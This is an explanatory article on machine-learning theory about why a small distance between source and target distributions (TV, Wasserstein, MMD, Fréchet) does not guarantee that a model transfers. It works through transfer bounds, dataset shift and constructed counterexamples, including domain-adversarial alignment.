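# Why similar data distributions do not guarantee that a model trained on one works on the other

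## What it means for distributions to be close and for a model to transfer

People train a machine-learning model on one collection of examples and then use it on another. Statistics treats both collections as samples from probability distributions. The training data come from the source distribution P, and the data on which the model has to work come from the target distribution Q. If P and Q were identical, a model that does well on fresh data from P would do equally well on Q. In practice they rarely are, so practitioners measure how far apart they are and take a small value as a sign that the model will transfer. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on which measure they use.

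Suppose a program is trained on one hospital's chest scans to detect pneumonia, and a second hospital wants to use it. An input x is a scan, and its label y is the diagnosis. Each hospital has a joint distribution over pairs (x, y), which describes how often each kind of scan occurs with each diagnosis, and an input marginal, which is the distribution of the scans alone. The second hospital may well have thousands of scans but very few confirmed diagnoses, in which case it can compare only the marginals. Below, P and Q denote joint distributions unless marginals are specified.

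A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model h on Q, written R_Q(h), is its average loss over Q. With this 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate.

### Performance drop and transfer gap

Transfer can be measured in two ways. The performance drop is one model's risk on the target minus its risk on the source, R_Q(h) − R_P(h). The transfer gap compares two models on the target, one trained on the source and one trained on the target. Let A be the learner, meaning the whole training procedure, including the architecture, optimiser and stopping rule, and let A(P) be the model it returns when trained on P. The transfer gap is then R_Q(A(P)) − R_Q(A(Q)). For a hospital, this is how much worse an imported model performs there than one the hospital could have trained itself with the same procedure.

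Suppose hospital A trains a model that has a 5% error rate on A's own patients, and hospitals B and C are considering using it.

| Target hospital | Imported model, error at target | Home-trained model, error at target | Performance drop | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15% | 14% | 10 points | 1 point |
| C | 6% | 1% | 1 point | 5 points |

Hospital B has old scanners, and its images are hard for any model to read. The imported model's performance drops sharply there, yet B would gain almost nothing by training its own. Hospital C sees mostly clear-cut cases. The imported model performs well there, but it is still six times as error-prone as a model C could have had. Ranking the two transfers by the drop in performance therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by the gap between the imported model and the best one each hospital could have.

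Both quantities appear in the literature on dataset condensation, the attempt to replace a large training set with a small synthetic one. Chen and Selvan (2025), in *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation*, call the absolute value of the drop a "model-specific discrepancy" and the absolute value of the gap a "generalization discrepancy". They define the gap for a specific learner because several models can fit the training data equally well and still differ on the target, so the gap depends on which one the optimiser finds. Where training involves chance, they average the risk over training runs. Taking the absolute value hides the sign of the transfer gap, which can be negative if the learner happens to do better on the target after training on source data than after training on target data.

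### One formula, several distances

Many of the usual distances between distributions share one form, the integral probability metric (IPM). Choose a set F of functions, the test class. Each function f in F assigns a number to every data point and so has a mean under P and a mean under Q. The IPM is the largest difference between those means that any function in the class attains (strictly, the supremum):

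D_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|

These distances differ only in the choice of F. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) go through the standard choices in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*.

If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the result is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. Many authors halve it, which gives the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any single event, and the numbers below follow that convention. Total variation also belongs to the φ-divergences, a family that compares densities through their ratio and includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009), it is the only non-trivial member of both families, so results about IPMs do not automatically carry over to Kullback–Leibler.

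If F is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points, the IPM is the Wasserstein-1 distance. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) describes the same distance as the least work needed to turn one pile of dirt into another, where work is mass times distance carried. The two descriptions agree only for Wasserstein-1, because higher-order Wasserstein distances, which raise the carrying distance to a power, are not IPMs.

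The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how similar two data points are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²) is a common one, and its bandwidth σ sets the scale on which points count as near each other. Every kernel generates a space of functions with its own norm, and for a kernel like the Gaussian a function that wiggles quickly has a large norm. F is the unit ball of that space, the functions with norm at most 1. For this choice the supremum has a closed form:

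MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q (y is a data point, not a label). The first two terms measure how similar points from the same distribution are to each other, and the last term measures how similar points from P are to points from Q.

Bischoff and colleagues build up the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from averages. With x as the only feature, the MMD is the difference between the two means. Adding x² as a feature makes the MMD also reflect a difference in variance, but it is still zero for two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if their shapes are quite different. More features capture more moments, and the Gaussian kernel covers infinitely many.

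MMD is also easy to estimate, though this has no bearing on whether it is the relevant quantity. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that estimating total variation by substituting two samples for the two distributions does not work in general. Two samples from the same continuous distribution have no points in common, so the estimate takes its maximum value. For Wasserstein-1, the substitution works but converges slowly when the data have many dimensions. For MMD with a bounded kernel that depends only on x − x′, the rate of convergence does not depend on the dimension.

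### Comparing frequencies

Another way to compare distributions is by their Fourier transforms. The characteristic function of P is φ_P(ω) = E_P[exp(iω·x)], the average of a complex wave of frequency ω over the data. Two distributions are equal exactly when their characteristic functions agree at every frequency. A characteristic-function discrepancy measures how much these functions differ, and there are two common ways to combine the differences across all frequencies into one number.

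One is a weighted L2 distance: square the difference at each frequency, average with weights Λ(ω), and take the root. This turns out to be an MMD under another name. Suppose the kernel has the form k(x, y) = ψ(x − y) with ψ bounded and continuous. Written as a double integral, the squared MMD is

∬ ψ(x − y) d(P − Q)(x) d(P − Q)(y)

Bochner's theorem states that such a ψ is always a mixture of waves, ψ(x − y) = ∫ exp(−iω·(x − y)) dΛ(ω), with non-negative weights Λ of finite total. Insert this and change the order of integration. For each ω the integral over y gives φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω), the integral over x gives its complex conjugate, and their product is the squared modulus:

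MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

Chen and Selvan point out that the converse also holds: any finite set of frequency weights defines a kernel, and the L2 discrepancy with those weights is exactly that kernel's MMD. *Generative neural networks for characteristic functions* (2024) interprets the formula as how far apart the characteristic functions are, on average, at a frequency drawn at random from Λ. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, Λ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/σ, so frequencies well above 1/σ contribute very little.

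The other reduction takes the largest difference over all frequencies, sup |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|. This is an IPM whose test class consists of the waves. It has no weights, so a discrepancy at a very high frequency counts in full. Its value can differ greatly from that of the L2 version for the same pair of distributions.

### Fitted Gaussians

For images, distances between raw pixels are a poor guide, since a white dog and a black dog come out far apart. Researchers therefore often pass each image through a trained neural network and compare the network's internal activations, or features. The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud of features by a Gaussian with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and compares the Gaussians:

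d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians. When the features come from the image network InceptionV3, it is called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a widely used score for image generators. Bischoff and colleagues point out that estimates from finite samples are biased and that resizing or compressing the images changes the score. They also note that different images can have the same features, so two sets of images can match perfectly in feature space and still differ.

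### Zero, and nearly zero

A distance in the mathematical sense must be zero only when the two distributions are equal. Total variation, Wasserstein-1 and the supremum version of the characteristic-function discrepancy meet this requirement. The Fréchet distance does not, since it is zero whenever means and covariances agree. MMD meets it for some kernels, which are called "characteristic". Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that a bounded continuous kernel of the form ψ(x − y) is characteristic exactly when its weights Λ cover every band of frequencies. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of order four is not, because its MMD is zero for any two distributions that agree in their first four moments. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) discusses this polynomial kernel as a test for simulated particle-physics data.

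This property concerns only a distance of exactly zero, which real comparisons never produce. It does not limit how much a model's loss can differ between two distributions at a distance of 0.001.

Two pairs of distributions on the number line illustrate this. In the first, "points", P has all its probability at 0 and Q has all its probability at 0.01. The second, "ripple", follows a construction by Sriperumbudur and colleagues. Q is uniform between −1 and 1, and P has the density of Q multiplied by 1 + ½ sin(100πx), so P's density oscillates rapidly around Q's. Direct calculation gives the following values.

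| Measure | Points | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (0 to 1) | 1 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |
| Characteristic functions, supremum (0 to 2) | 2 | 0.25 |
| Fréchet distance, with x itself as the feature | 0.01 | 0.0016 |

If P puts all its mass at x = 0 and Q puts all its mass at x = 0.01, their total variation distance is the largest possible, but their Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.01. Each distance is informative for a different kind of model. A model whose loss is 0 below x = 0.005 and 1 above it makes no errors on P and is always wrong on Q. A model whose loss changes gradually with x has almost the same loss on both.

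This Gaussian kernel's weights on frequencies have a standard deviation of 1, so the ripple, with a frequency of 100π (about 314), barely affects the MMD. But a model whose loss at x is ½(1 + sin(100πx)) has a risk of 0.5 on Q and 0.625 on P, a difference more than a hundred times the MMD. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that for other kernels too, under fairly mild conditions, there are always distinct distributions with an MMD below any chosen threshold. When they drew 1,000 points from each distribution in such a pair, the estimated MMD shrank towards zero as the ripple got finer. A loss that oscillates in step with the ripple is contrived, and these results don't show whether a real learner would ever return such a model.

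Bischoff and colleagues point out that the MMD with a Gaussian kernel tends to zero when the bandwidth σ is very large or very small, so a low value can come from the choice of σ.

### What can shift

The distances above measure how much a distribution has changed, but what has changed matters at least as much for a model. A joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) is the marginal distribution of the inputs and P(y | x) is the conditional distribution of labels given inputs, and either factor can change.

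Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the second hospital may have older patients, but a given scan is equally likely to be labeled pneumonia at both hospitals. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). If the second hospital uses a stricter definition of pneumonia, the same scan can be labeled positive at the first hospital and negative at the second.

Label shift is easiest to describe with the factors the other way round, P(x, y) = P(y)P(x | y). The share of each label, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia might affect 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at the other, while ill patients' scans look alike at both, as do healthy patients' scans. Label shift usually changes both P(x) and P(y | x). If a shadow appears on 80% of ill patients' scans and 10% of healthy patients'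 scans, a patient whose scan shows it has a 47% probability of pneumonia at the first hospital and 77% at the second.

Comparing input marginals cannot detect concept shift, whichever distance is used. If two hospitals see the same distribution of scans but diagnose them differently, even the total variation distance between the marginals is zero. Comparing inputs separately within each class, as is common in dataset condensation, misses pure label shift. Chen and Selvan note that matching the inputs class by class recovers the joint distribution only if the class proportions also match.

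Every distance defined so far is what Chen and Selvan call "purely distributional", meaning its definition does not involve a loss, a set of available models or a learner. Whether a small value of such a distance limits the transfer gap or the performance drop depends on further conditions. In theory, an IPM bounds the transfer gap if its test class contains the losses of all the models the learner might return and the learner comes close to minimising its training risk. The remaining questions are how often real distances, models and data meet those conditions, what happens when they do not, and whether discrepancies built around the task do better.

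## Theory: when a small distance does limit the loss

The most direct guarantee concerns a single model. For a model h, let ℓ_h be the function that gives its loss on each labelled example (x, y). The loss class is the set of these functions, one for each model the learner could return. A model's risks on P and Q are the means of ℓ_h under the two distributions, so if the test class F of an IPM contains the loss class, then

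|R_Q(h) − R_P(h)| ≤ D_F(P, Q) for every available model h.

This inequality limits the performance drop for any model h in the class, including a badly trained one, because it does not depend on how h was chosen. The transfer gap involves two models trained on different data, so bounding it requires one more assumption.

### The transfer bound

Chen and Selvan assume that the learner is nearly optimal: whatever distribution it trains on, it returns a model whose risk on that distribution is within ε of the lowest risk in the class. Their Proposition 3 then limits the transfer gap to 2·D_F(P, Q) + 2ε. Their proof actually gives a slightly stronger result:

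|R_Q(A(P)) − R_Q(A(Q))| ≤ 2·D_F(P, Q) + ε

Write h_P for the source-trained model A(P) and h_Q for the target-trained model A(Q). The proof adds and subtracts two source risks, which splits the gap into three terms:

R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q) = [R_Q(h_P) − R_P(h_P)] + [R_P(h_P) − R_P(h_Q)] + [R_P(h_Q) − R_Q(h_Q)]

The first term is the performance drop of the source-trained model, which is at most D_F(P, Q). The second term compares the two models on the source, where h_P is within ε of the best available model. Since h_Q is one of the available models, h_P can be worse than it by at most ε. The third term is the difference between the target-trained model's risks on source and target, which is also at most D_F(P, Q). Adding the three limits gives 2·D_F(P, Q) + ε.

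The target loss of h_P can be at most ε lower than that of h_Q, because h_Q is within ε of the lowest possible target loss. The signed transfer gap therefore lies between −ε and 2·D_F(P, Q) + ε. If training involves chance, the same argument works with averages over training runs.

The distance counts twice because a move from source to target can raise the risk of one model while it lowers the risk of another. No factor smaller than 2 works in general, as an example shows. Suppose the scans at two hospitals carry no information about pneumonia, and the class contains only two models, "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia". Half the patients at the source hospital have pneumonia, compared with 47% at the target, and the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.03. Both models are wrong half the time on the source, so a learner can choose "always pneumonia" and be optimal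 there. On the target, that model is wrong for 53% of patients, while "never pneumonia", which a learner trained on the target would choose, is wrong for 47%. The gap is 0.06, twice the distance.

Such bounds are much older than the literature on dataset condensation. Chen and Selvan call them classical in domain adaptation, which studies how to train on one distribution for use on another. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, trace the first one to Ben-David and colleagues in 2007. Ben-David and colleagues bounded a classifier's target error by the sum of its source error, the total variation between the input marginals, and a term for the disagreement between the two labelling rules. Later authors proved versions for other losses, for MMD and for Wasserstein distances. Most of these results bound the target risk using the source risk, so they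 concern the performance drop. Chen and Selvan's version makes the learner explicit and compares the two models it produces.

A small distance guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the distance is large. In an example from Chen and Selvan, the target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and each input x is labelled by its sign. The source consists of two labelled points, −1 and +1, and the models are thresholds. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum, so the bound gives no information. Yet a learner that places its threshold midway between the two points makes no errors on the target. Any other threshold t between −1 and 1 fits the two points equally well but has a target error of |t|/2, which can approach 50%. The target error here therefore depends entirely on how the learner chooses among models with equal training loss.

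### The price of each distance

The loss class rarely lies inside a standard test class, but rescaling can often put it there. The test class for Wasserstein-1 contains the 1-Lipschitz functions. If a loss has Lipschitz constant L, dividing it by L makes it 1-Lipschitz, so the means of the rescaled loss under P and Q differ by at most W₁(P, Q). The risks therefore differ by at most L·W₁(P, Q). The same argument works for MMD, with the loss's norm in the kernel's function space in place of L. For total variation in the halved convention, a loss with values between 0 and 1 needs no rescaling, and the bound for a loss with values between 0 and 10 is 10 times as large.

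A less familiar bound uses the supremum version of the characteristic-function discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two characteristic functions. If the loss is a constant plus a mixture of waves with total absolute weight a, the two risks differ by at most a times this discrepancy. Chen and Selvan write that characteristic-function discrepancies give no direct guarantee about performance because they are purely distributional. That is true when nothing is known about the loss, but it is equally true of MMD and Wasserstein-1.

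The "ripple" pair from the previous section shows the effect of these constants. A model whose loss oscillates in step with the density has risks on the two distributions that differ by 0.125. The last column gives the limit each distance places on that difference.

| Distance | Condition on the loss of every model | Bound on the transfer gap | Limit on the difference in risk, ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
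| Total variation (TV) | Values between 0 and 1 | 2·TV + ε | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein-1 | Lipschitz constant at most L | 2L·W₁ + ε | 0.25 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Kernel norm at most M | 2M·MMD + ε | None of any use |
| Characteristic functions, supremum (CF) | Constant plus waves of total weight at most a | 2a·CF + ε | 0.125 |

The Wasserstein distance in this example is 0.0016 and the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 157, so the average loss on the two distributions can differ by at most 0.25. MMD gives no useful limit here because the kernel norm divides a function's content at each frequency by the kernel's weight there. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the weight at the ripple's frequency is smaller than at frequency zero by a factor of about e^49,000. The theorem still holds for this loss, but its constant is far too large for an MMD of 0.001 to offset.

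If the joint total variation between source and target is 0.03 and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the transfer gap is at most 0.06 + ε for any model class. A bound on total variation can come from knowing how the data arose. For example, if 97% of the target cases follow the source distribution and the other 3% come from a new clinic, total variation cannot exceed 0.03, however different the new clinic's patients are.

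Now suppose the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.02 and the losses have Lipschitz constants of up to 50. The bound is 2 × 50 × 0.02 = 2, plus ε. This is uninformative, because the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1. A Lipschitz constant of 50 allows the loss to climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.02, the average distance an example moves, so the bound allows for every example going from right to wrong. The Wasserstein distance would have to be 0.0006 to give the same guarantee as in the first case.

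Whether a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 is small depends on the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every coordinate by 100 makes the distance 100 times larger and L 100 times smaller, so their product, which bounds the difference in risk, stays the same.

### Which conditions fail in practice

The guarantee depends on five conditions, some harder to meet than others. The distance must compare joint distributions, and its test class must cover the losses. The constant in the bound must be finite and should preferably be modest. The learner must be nearly optimal, and the user must care about average loss.

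In practice the distance often compares only the inputs, so a valid bound needs an extra term for concept shift. Redko and colleagues tabulate the main results in domain adaptation and mark every MMD and Wasserstein bound in the table as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

Someone with enough labelled target examples to compare the joint distributions can also use those examples to measure the source-trained model's risk directly. With 1,000 examples and an error rate near 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point. The bound is more useful where direct measurement takes a lot of computation, as in dataset condensation, where each candidate training set would require training a new model. Chen and Selvan give this as one of two reasons to minimise a distance instead of the gap itself. The other is that the bound covers every nearly optimal learner,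 whereas a small measured gap may depend on a lucky choice among equally good models.

Comparing distributions in feature space restricts the test class. Suppose a network g turns each image into features. Chen and Selvan show that an IPM between the two sets of features equals an IPM between the original distributions, with test functions that depend on the image only through those features. This restriction does no harm if the model under study uses the same features and the comparison includes the labels. If the model responds to something in the image that g discards, its loss lies outside the test class and the bound no longer applies.

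These bounds also need a finite constant, which common losses may lack. The 0–1 loss jumps at the model's decision boundary, so as a function of a continuous input it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It also has no finite norm in a Gaussian kernel's space, which contains only smooth functions. Only total variation gives a bound for the 0–1 loss without further assumptions. The logarithmic loss, which many classifiers minimise in training, can change gradually with the input but has no upper limit, so total variation gives no bound unless the loss is capped.

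Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) note in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a neural network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If ten layers each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, the constant for the whole network is only guaranteed to be at most 3^10 = 59,049. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound can use a smaller value only if it has been proved.

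Near-optimal training seems the most doubtful assumption for large networks, since no one can check that an optimiser has come within ε of the lowest possible risk. But to bound the second term in the upper limit on the gap, the proof needs only the much weaker condition R_P(h_P) ≤ R_P(h_Q) + ε, which means that the source-trained model does at most ε worse on the source than the target-trained model. This is plausible even when both models are far from the optimum. It can fail if the source sample is small and h_P overfits it, because R_P measures risk on the source distribution, not on the training set.

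The last condition is that the user wants to know the average loss, since a bound on the average still permits large harm to a small group. With a total variation of 0.03, all the labels in a group that makes up 3% of patients may have changed. The source-trained model could be wrong about every patient in that group while the average gap stays at 0.03, well inside the bound. Worst-case criteria, such as robustness to small hostile changes in the input, replace the loss at x with the largest loss near x. The bound carries over to them only if the test class contains these new loss functions, and it then uses constants specific to those functions.

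### Estimating the distance from samples

So far the distances have been between distributions, but anyone who computes one has only samples. Let Q̂ be a sample of N target examples, and suppose that no function in F takes values beyond ±b. Chen and Selvan's Proposition 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D_F(P, Q) ≤ D_F(P, Q̂) + 2·Rad_N(F) + b·√(2 ln(2/δ)/N)

By the triangle inequality, the distance from P to Q is at most the distance from P to the sample plus the distance from the sample to Q. The last two terms limit the distance from the sample to Q. Rad_N(F) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely functions in F can follow random plus and minus signs attached to N examples. It limits the average distance between a sample and its distribution. Replacing one example changes the distance by at most 2b/N, so the distance rarely lies far above its average, and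 the square-root term accounts for the excess.

In dataset condensation, every point in the synthetic set P is known, so only the target side involves sampling error. The inequality also holds for all synthetic sets at once, including those built using Q̂. If P is instead a population known only through a sample, the source side needs a similar pair of terms.

Inserting this into the transfer bound gives a limit on the gap in terms of something measurable:

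transfer gap ≤ 2·D_F(P, Q̂) + 4·Rad_N(F) + 2b·√(2 ln(2/δ)/N) + ε

Whether the complexity term shrinks as N grows depends on F. Chen and Selvan stress that it is not enough for the functions in F to be bounded. If F contains functions that can match any pattern of signs on any N examples, Rad_N(F) stays at its maximum however large N is, and the inequality gives no useful bound. Restricting F to avoid this conflicts with the requirement that F cover the loss class, which calls for a large F.

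MMD avoids the complexity problem if its kernel is bounded. For a kernel with values up to K, the sampling terms become 2√(K/N) + √(2K ln(2/δ)/N). A Gaussian kernel has K = 1, so with N = 10,000 target examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the terms add up to 0.047. In *Statistical Inference for Generative Models with Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Briol, Barp and colleagues (2019) prove a similar limit, proportional to 1/√n, on the MMD between a distribution and a sample of n examples from it.

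Briol and colleagues cite a rate of n^(−1/d) for Wasserstein-1 in more than two dimensions. Halving the error takes four times as many examples with MMD, whatever the dimension, but 2^d times as many with Wasserstein-1, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. Briol and colleagues add that the Wasserstein rate improves for data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as images may. MMD's advantage is also limited because its rate applies only to the distance. The transfer bound multiplies that distance by the kernel norm M, which can be very large for high-dimensional data.

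Arora and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample drawn from it can be large even when the sample is large. Their example is a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so that almost all of its points lie at a distance of about 1 from the centre. When d is large, two independent draws are almost always about 1.4 apart. The chance that a new draw falls within 1.2 of any of m sample points is at most m times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with d. Unless m is exponential in d, turning the sample into the full distribution therefore means moving nearly all the probability a distance of at least 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance between the two is at least 1.1. A single point at the centre would be closer to the Gaussian than the sample is, at a distance of about 1.

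This can make a measured distance too large or too small. Two independent samples from the same Gaussian are also at least 1.1 apart, so a comparison of source and target samples can show a large distance when nothing has shifted. A generator that has only memorised its training examples has a Wasserstein distance of roughly zero to those examples, but more than 1.1 to the distribution they came from.

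Arora and colleagues propose a smaller test class, the functions that a neural network with p parameters can compute. They call the resulting IPM the neural net distance. A sample of roughly p/η² points, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate it to within η. They see a drawback in that the distance can be close to zero for very different distributions. For example, no network of this size can distinguish the full Gaussian from a set of points about as large as that sample.

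This is a serious defect for someone who wants to generate varied images, but not necessarily for transfer. If the test class contains the losses of all the models the learner might return, a difference that no function in the class detects cannot change any model's risk. The result then reduces to the familiar fact that training on enough examples is nearly as good as training on the whole distribution. However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee when p is too large, as it is for a network with more parameters than there are examples.

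### Three sources of error

Chen and Selvan distinguish three reasons a small measured distance can fail to produce a good model. Estimation error is the difference between the target distribution and the sample used to represent it. Optimisation error is the learner's ε, plus any failure to find the closest training set when one is being constructed. Transfer error arises in going from a small distance to a small loss, and depends on whether the test class covers the loss class and with what constant.

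A worked example shows their relative sizes. Suppose a condensed training set has a measured MMD of 0.01 to the target sample, computed with a Gaussian kernel on inputs and labels together. Suppose also that the losses have kernel norm at most 10 and that ε is 0.01.

| Contribution to the bound | 10,000 target examples | 1,000,000 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measured distance, 2M × 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
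| Estimation, 2M × sampling terms | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Optimisation, ε | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.15 | 0.30 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound places no limit on a loss between 0 and 1, almost entirely because of estimation error. With a million examples, it falls to 0.30. If the losses actually have a kernel norm of 100, the measured distance alone contributes 2.0, and neither more data nor better optimisation of the model will reduce this contribution. Chen and Selvan point out that experimental comparisons of condensation methods mix the three errors. A method whose test class does not cover the relevant losses can therefore reach a smaller measured discrepancy and still produce a less accurate model.

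## Theory: constructed cases in which close distributions transfer badly

The transfer bound limits the gap only when several conditions hold at once. Small examples, some with only two data points, show that when one condition fails, a model trained on the source can do badly on the target even if a measure of distance between them is zero or nearly zero. Every quantity in these examples can be worked out by hand, so readers can see which condition is responsible, but the examples don't show how common such failures are.

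### Identical inputs, opposite labels

Suppose two hospitals see the same distribution of scans, so every distance between their input distributions is zero. The source hospital records pneumonia as 1 and its absence as 0, and the target hospital uses the reverse code, which is the most extreme form of concept shift. A model that makes no errors at the source predicts the wrong label for every scan at the target. A model trained on the target's records would make no errors there, so the transfer gap is 1, the largest value possible with the 0–1 loss.

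The problem is visible when scans and labels are compared together. No scan has the same label at both hospitals, so the joint total variation is 1. In a milder, more realistic case, the hospitals agree on 92% of scans but label the borderline 8% differently because the target uses a stricter definition. The input distances are still all zero, but a model that is perfect at the source has an 8% error rate at the target, and the joint total variation is 0.08.

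### A small shift across a decision boundary

Even if the distributions being compared include the labels, their closeness does not guarantee transfer when the loss is discontinuous. Let the input x be a blood marker, measured relative to some reference value, and let a be a small positive number. At the source, half the patients have x = a and label −1, and half have x = 3a and label +1. At the target, the instrument reads 2a lower, so the negative patients have x = −a and the positive patients have x = a.

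The learner places a threshold midway between the two groups it is given. Trained on the source, it puts the threshold at 2a and makes no errors there. At the target, both groups lie below 2a, so the model labels every patient −1 and is wrong about half of them. Trained on the target, the same learner would put the threshold at 0 and make no errors there, so the transfer gap is 0.5.

For a = 0.01, direct calculation gives these distances:

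| Measure | Inputs only | Inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Total variation (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The measures disagree for the same reason as in the earlier "points" pair. No labelled example occurs at both hospitals, so total variation takes its maximum value, but turning one distribution into the other only requires moving all the probability by 0.02. MMD is small because a kernel of bandwidth 1 gives two points 0.02 apart a similarity of 0.9998.

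The model's loss depends on which side of 0.02 a patient falls. Positive patients sit at 0.03 at the source and 0.01 at the target, so a small shift is enough to make the model's correct predictions wrong. Because the loss jumps at 0.02, neither the Wasserstein bound nor the MMD bound applies. The total variation bound applies, but it only limits the gap between source and target loss to 2 + ε.

The error does not fall as a shrinks. With a = 0.0001, the Wasserstein-1 distance falls to 0.0002, and the model is still wrong about half the target patients. Without further information about the data, no Wasserstein-1 distance above zero is small enough to guarantee that this learner's model will work on the target.

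Dividing the marker by a, its standard deviation at the source, raises the Wasserstein distance to 2 and the MMD to 0.71, both large. This rescaling helps less if the marker is one of many features. If each patient also has 9,999 other measurements, independent and normally distributed with variance 1 at both hospitals, two patients are typically about 141 apart. A common rule sets the kernel's bandwidth to that distance, which brings the MMD back down to 0.011, although the learner that thresholds the marker still fails on half the target.

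### Features that discard the difference

Comparing features instead of raw inputs can reduce a large distance between distributions to zero. Chen and Selvan give an example in the plane with a feature map that keeps only a point's distance from the origin. The source consists of the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability one half, and the target consists of (0, 1) and (0, −1). All four points have the feature value 1, so the distance between the two feature distributions is zero by any measure.

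The example has no labels, but we can label (1, 0) and (0, 1) positive and the other two points negative. Half of each distribution is then positive, so the features and labels together also match exactly. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on the raw source points and splits the plane at right angles to the line between the class means. It learns the rule "positive if the first coordinate is above zero". Both target points have a first coordinate of exactly zero, so they lie on the boundary. Whichever label the rule gives to boundary points, it gets one target point right and the other wrong, so the error is 50%, no better than chance. Training on the target would give an error of zero. In the raw plane the distributions are far apart, with a total variation of 1, a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1.41 and an MMD of 0.63 at bandwidth 1.

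If the target is the source pair rotated along with its labels, the model makes no errors when the angle is below 90° and is always wrong when it is between 90° and 180°. The distance between features is zero at all of these angles.

If the classifier's only input is also the distance from the origin, it receives the value 1 for every case and gets half of them wrong, whichever distribution it was trained on. The transfer gap is then zero, which agrees with the zero distance between the feature distributions. A gap appears only when the classifier uses information that the compared features omit. This can happen when someone computes a Fréchet distance with an off-the-shelf image network and then trains a different network on the images.

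### Learned alignment

One family of domain-adaptation methods uses the same features for both purposes and trains them so that the distance becomes small. Given labelled source data and unlabelled target data, these methods choose a feature map g and a classifier f that minimise

R_P(f ∘ g) + α · D(g(P), g(Q))

Here g(P) and g(Q) are the distributions of the features, without labels, and α is the weight on matching them. In domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), introduced by Ganin and colleagues, a second network learns to tell source features from target features, and g is trained to make that network fail. The hope is that when the two feature distributions match, a classifier with low error on the source will also have low error on the target.

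Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that mapping every input to the same point makes any distance between the feature distributions zero. This failure is easy to notice because the source error also becomes large, so they construct a case in which the source error and the distance are both zero.

Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. On the raw inputs, the rule "1 if x lies between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both. Suppose a feature map g adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive input. Source and target features are now both uniform between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions has fallen from 2 to 0. But the label is 1 for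 source features above ½ and for target features below ½. Whatever label a classifier gives a feature value is therefore right in one distribution and wrong in the other. Its source and target errors always add up to 1, so a classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%.

A different alignment of the same data would have succeeded. If g reflects the target inputs by mapping x to 2 − x, the target features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but features above ½ now have label 1 in both distributions. Without target labels, the objective provides no basis for choosing the reflection over the shift.

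*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) makes the same point with a choice between two variables. Inputs lie in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source inputs are spread evenly over the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target inputs over the other two. The method may keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. Each coordinate has the same uniform distribution in source and target, and a threshold on either one classifies the source perfectly, because the upper source inputs are exactly those on the left. The vertical rule also makes no errors on the target, but the horizontal rule gets every target input wrong. Johansson and colleagues stress that the example makes an assumption very favourable to the method, that some feature has the same distribution in source and target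 and determines the label in both. Even so, the available data do not show which feature that is.

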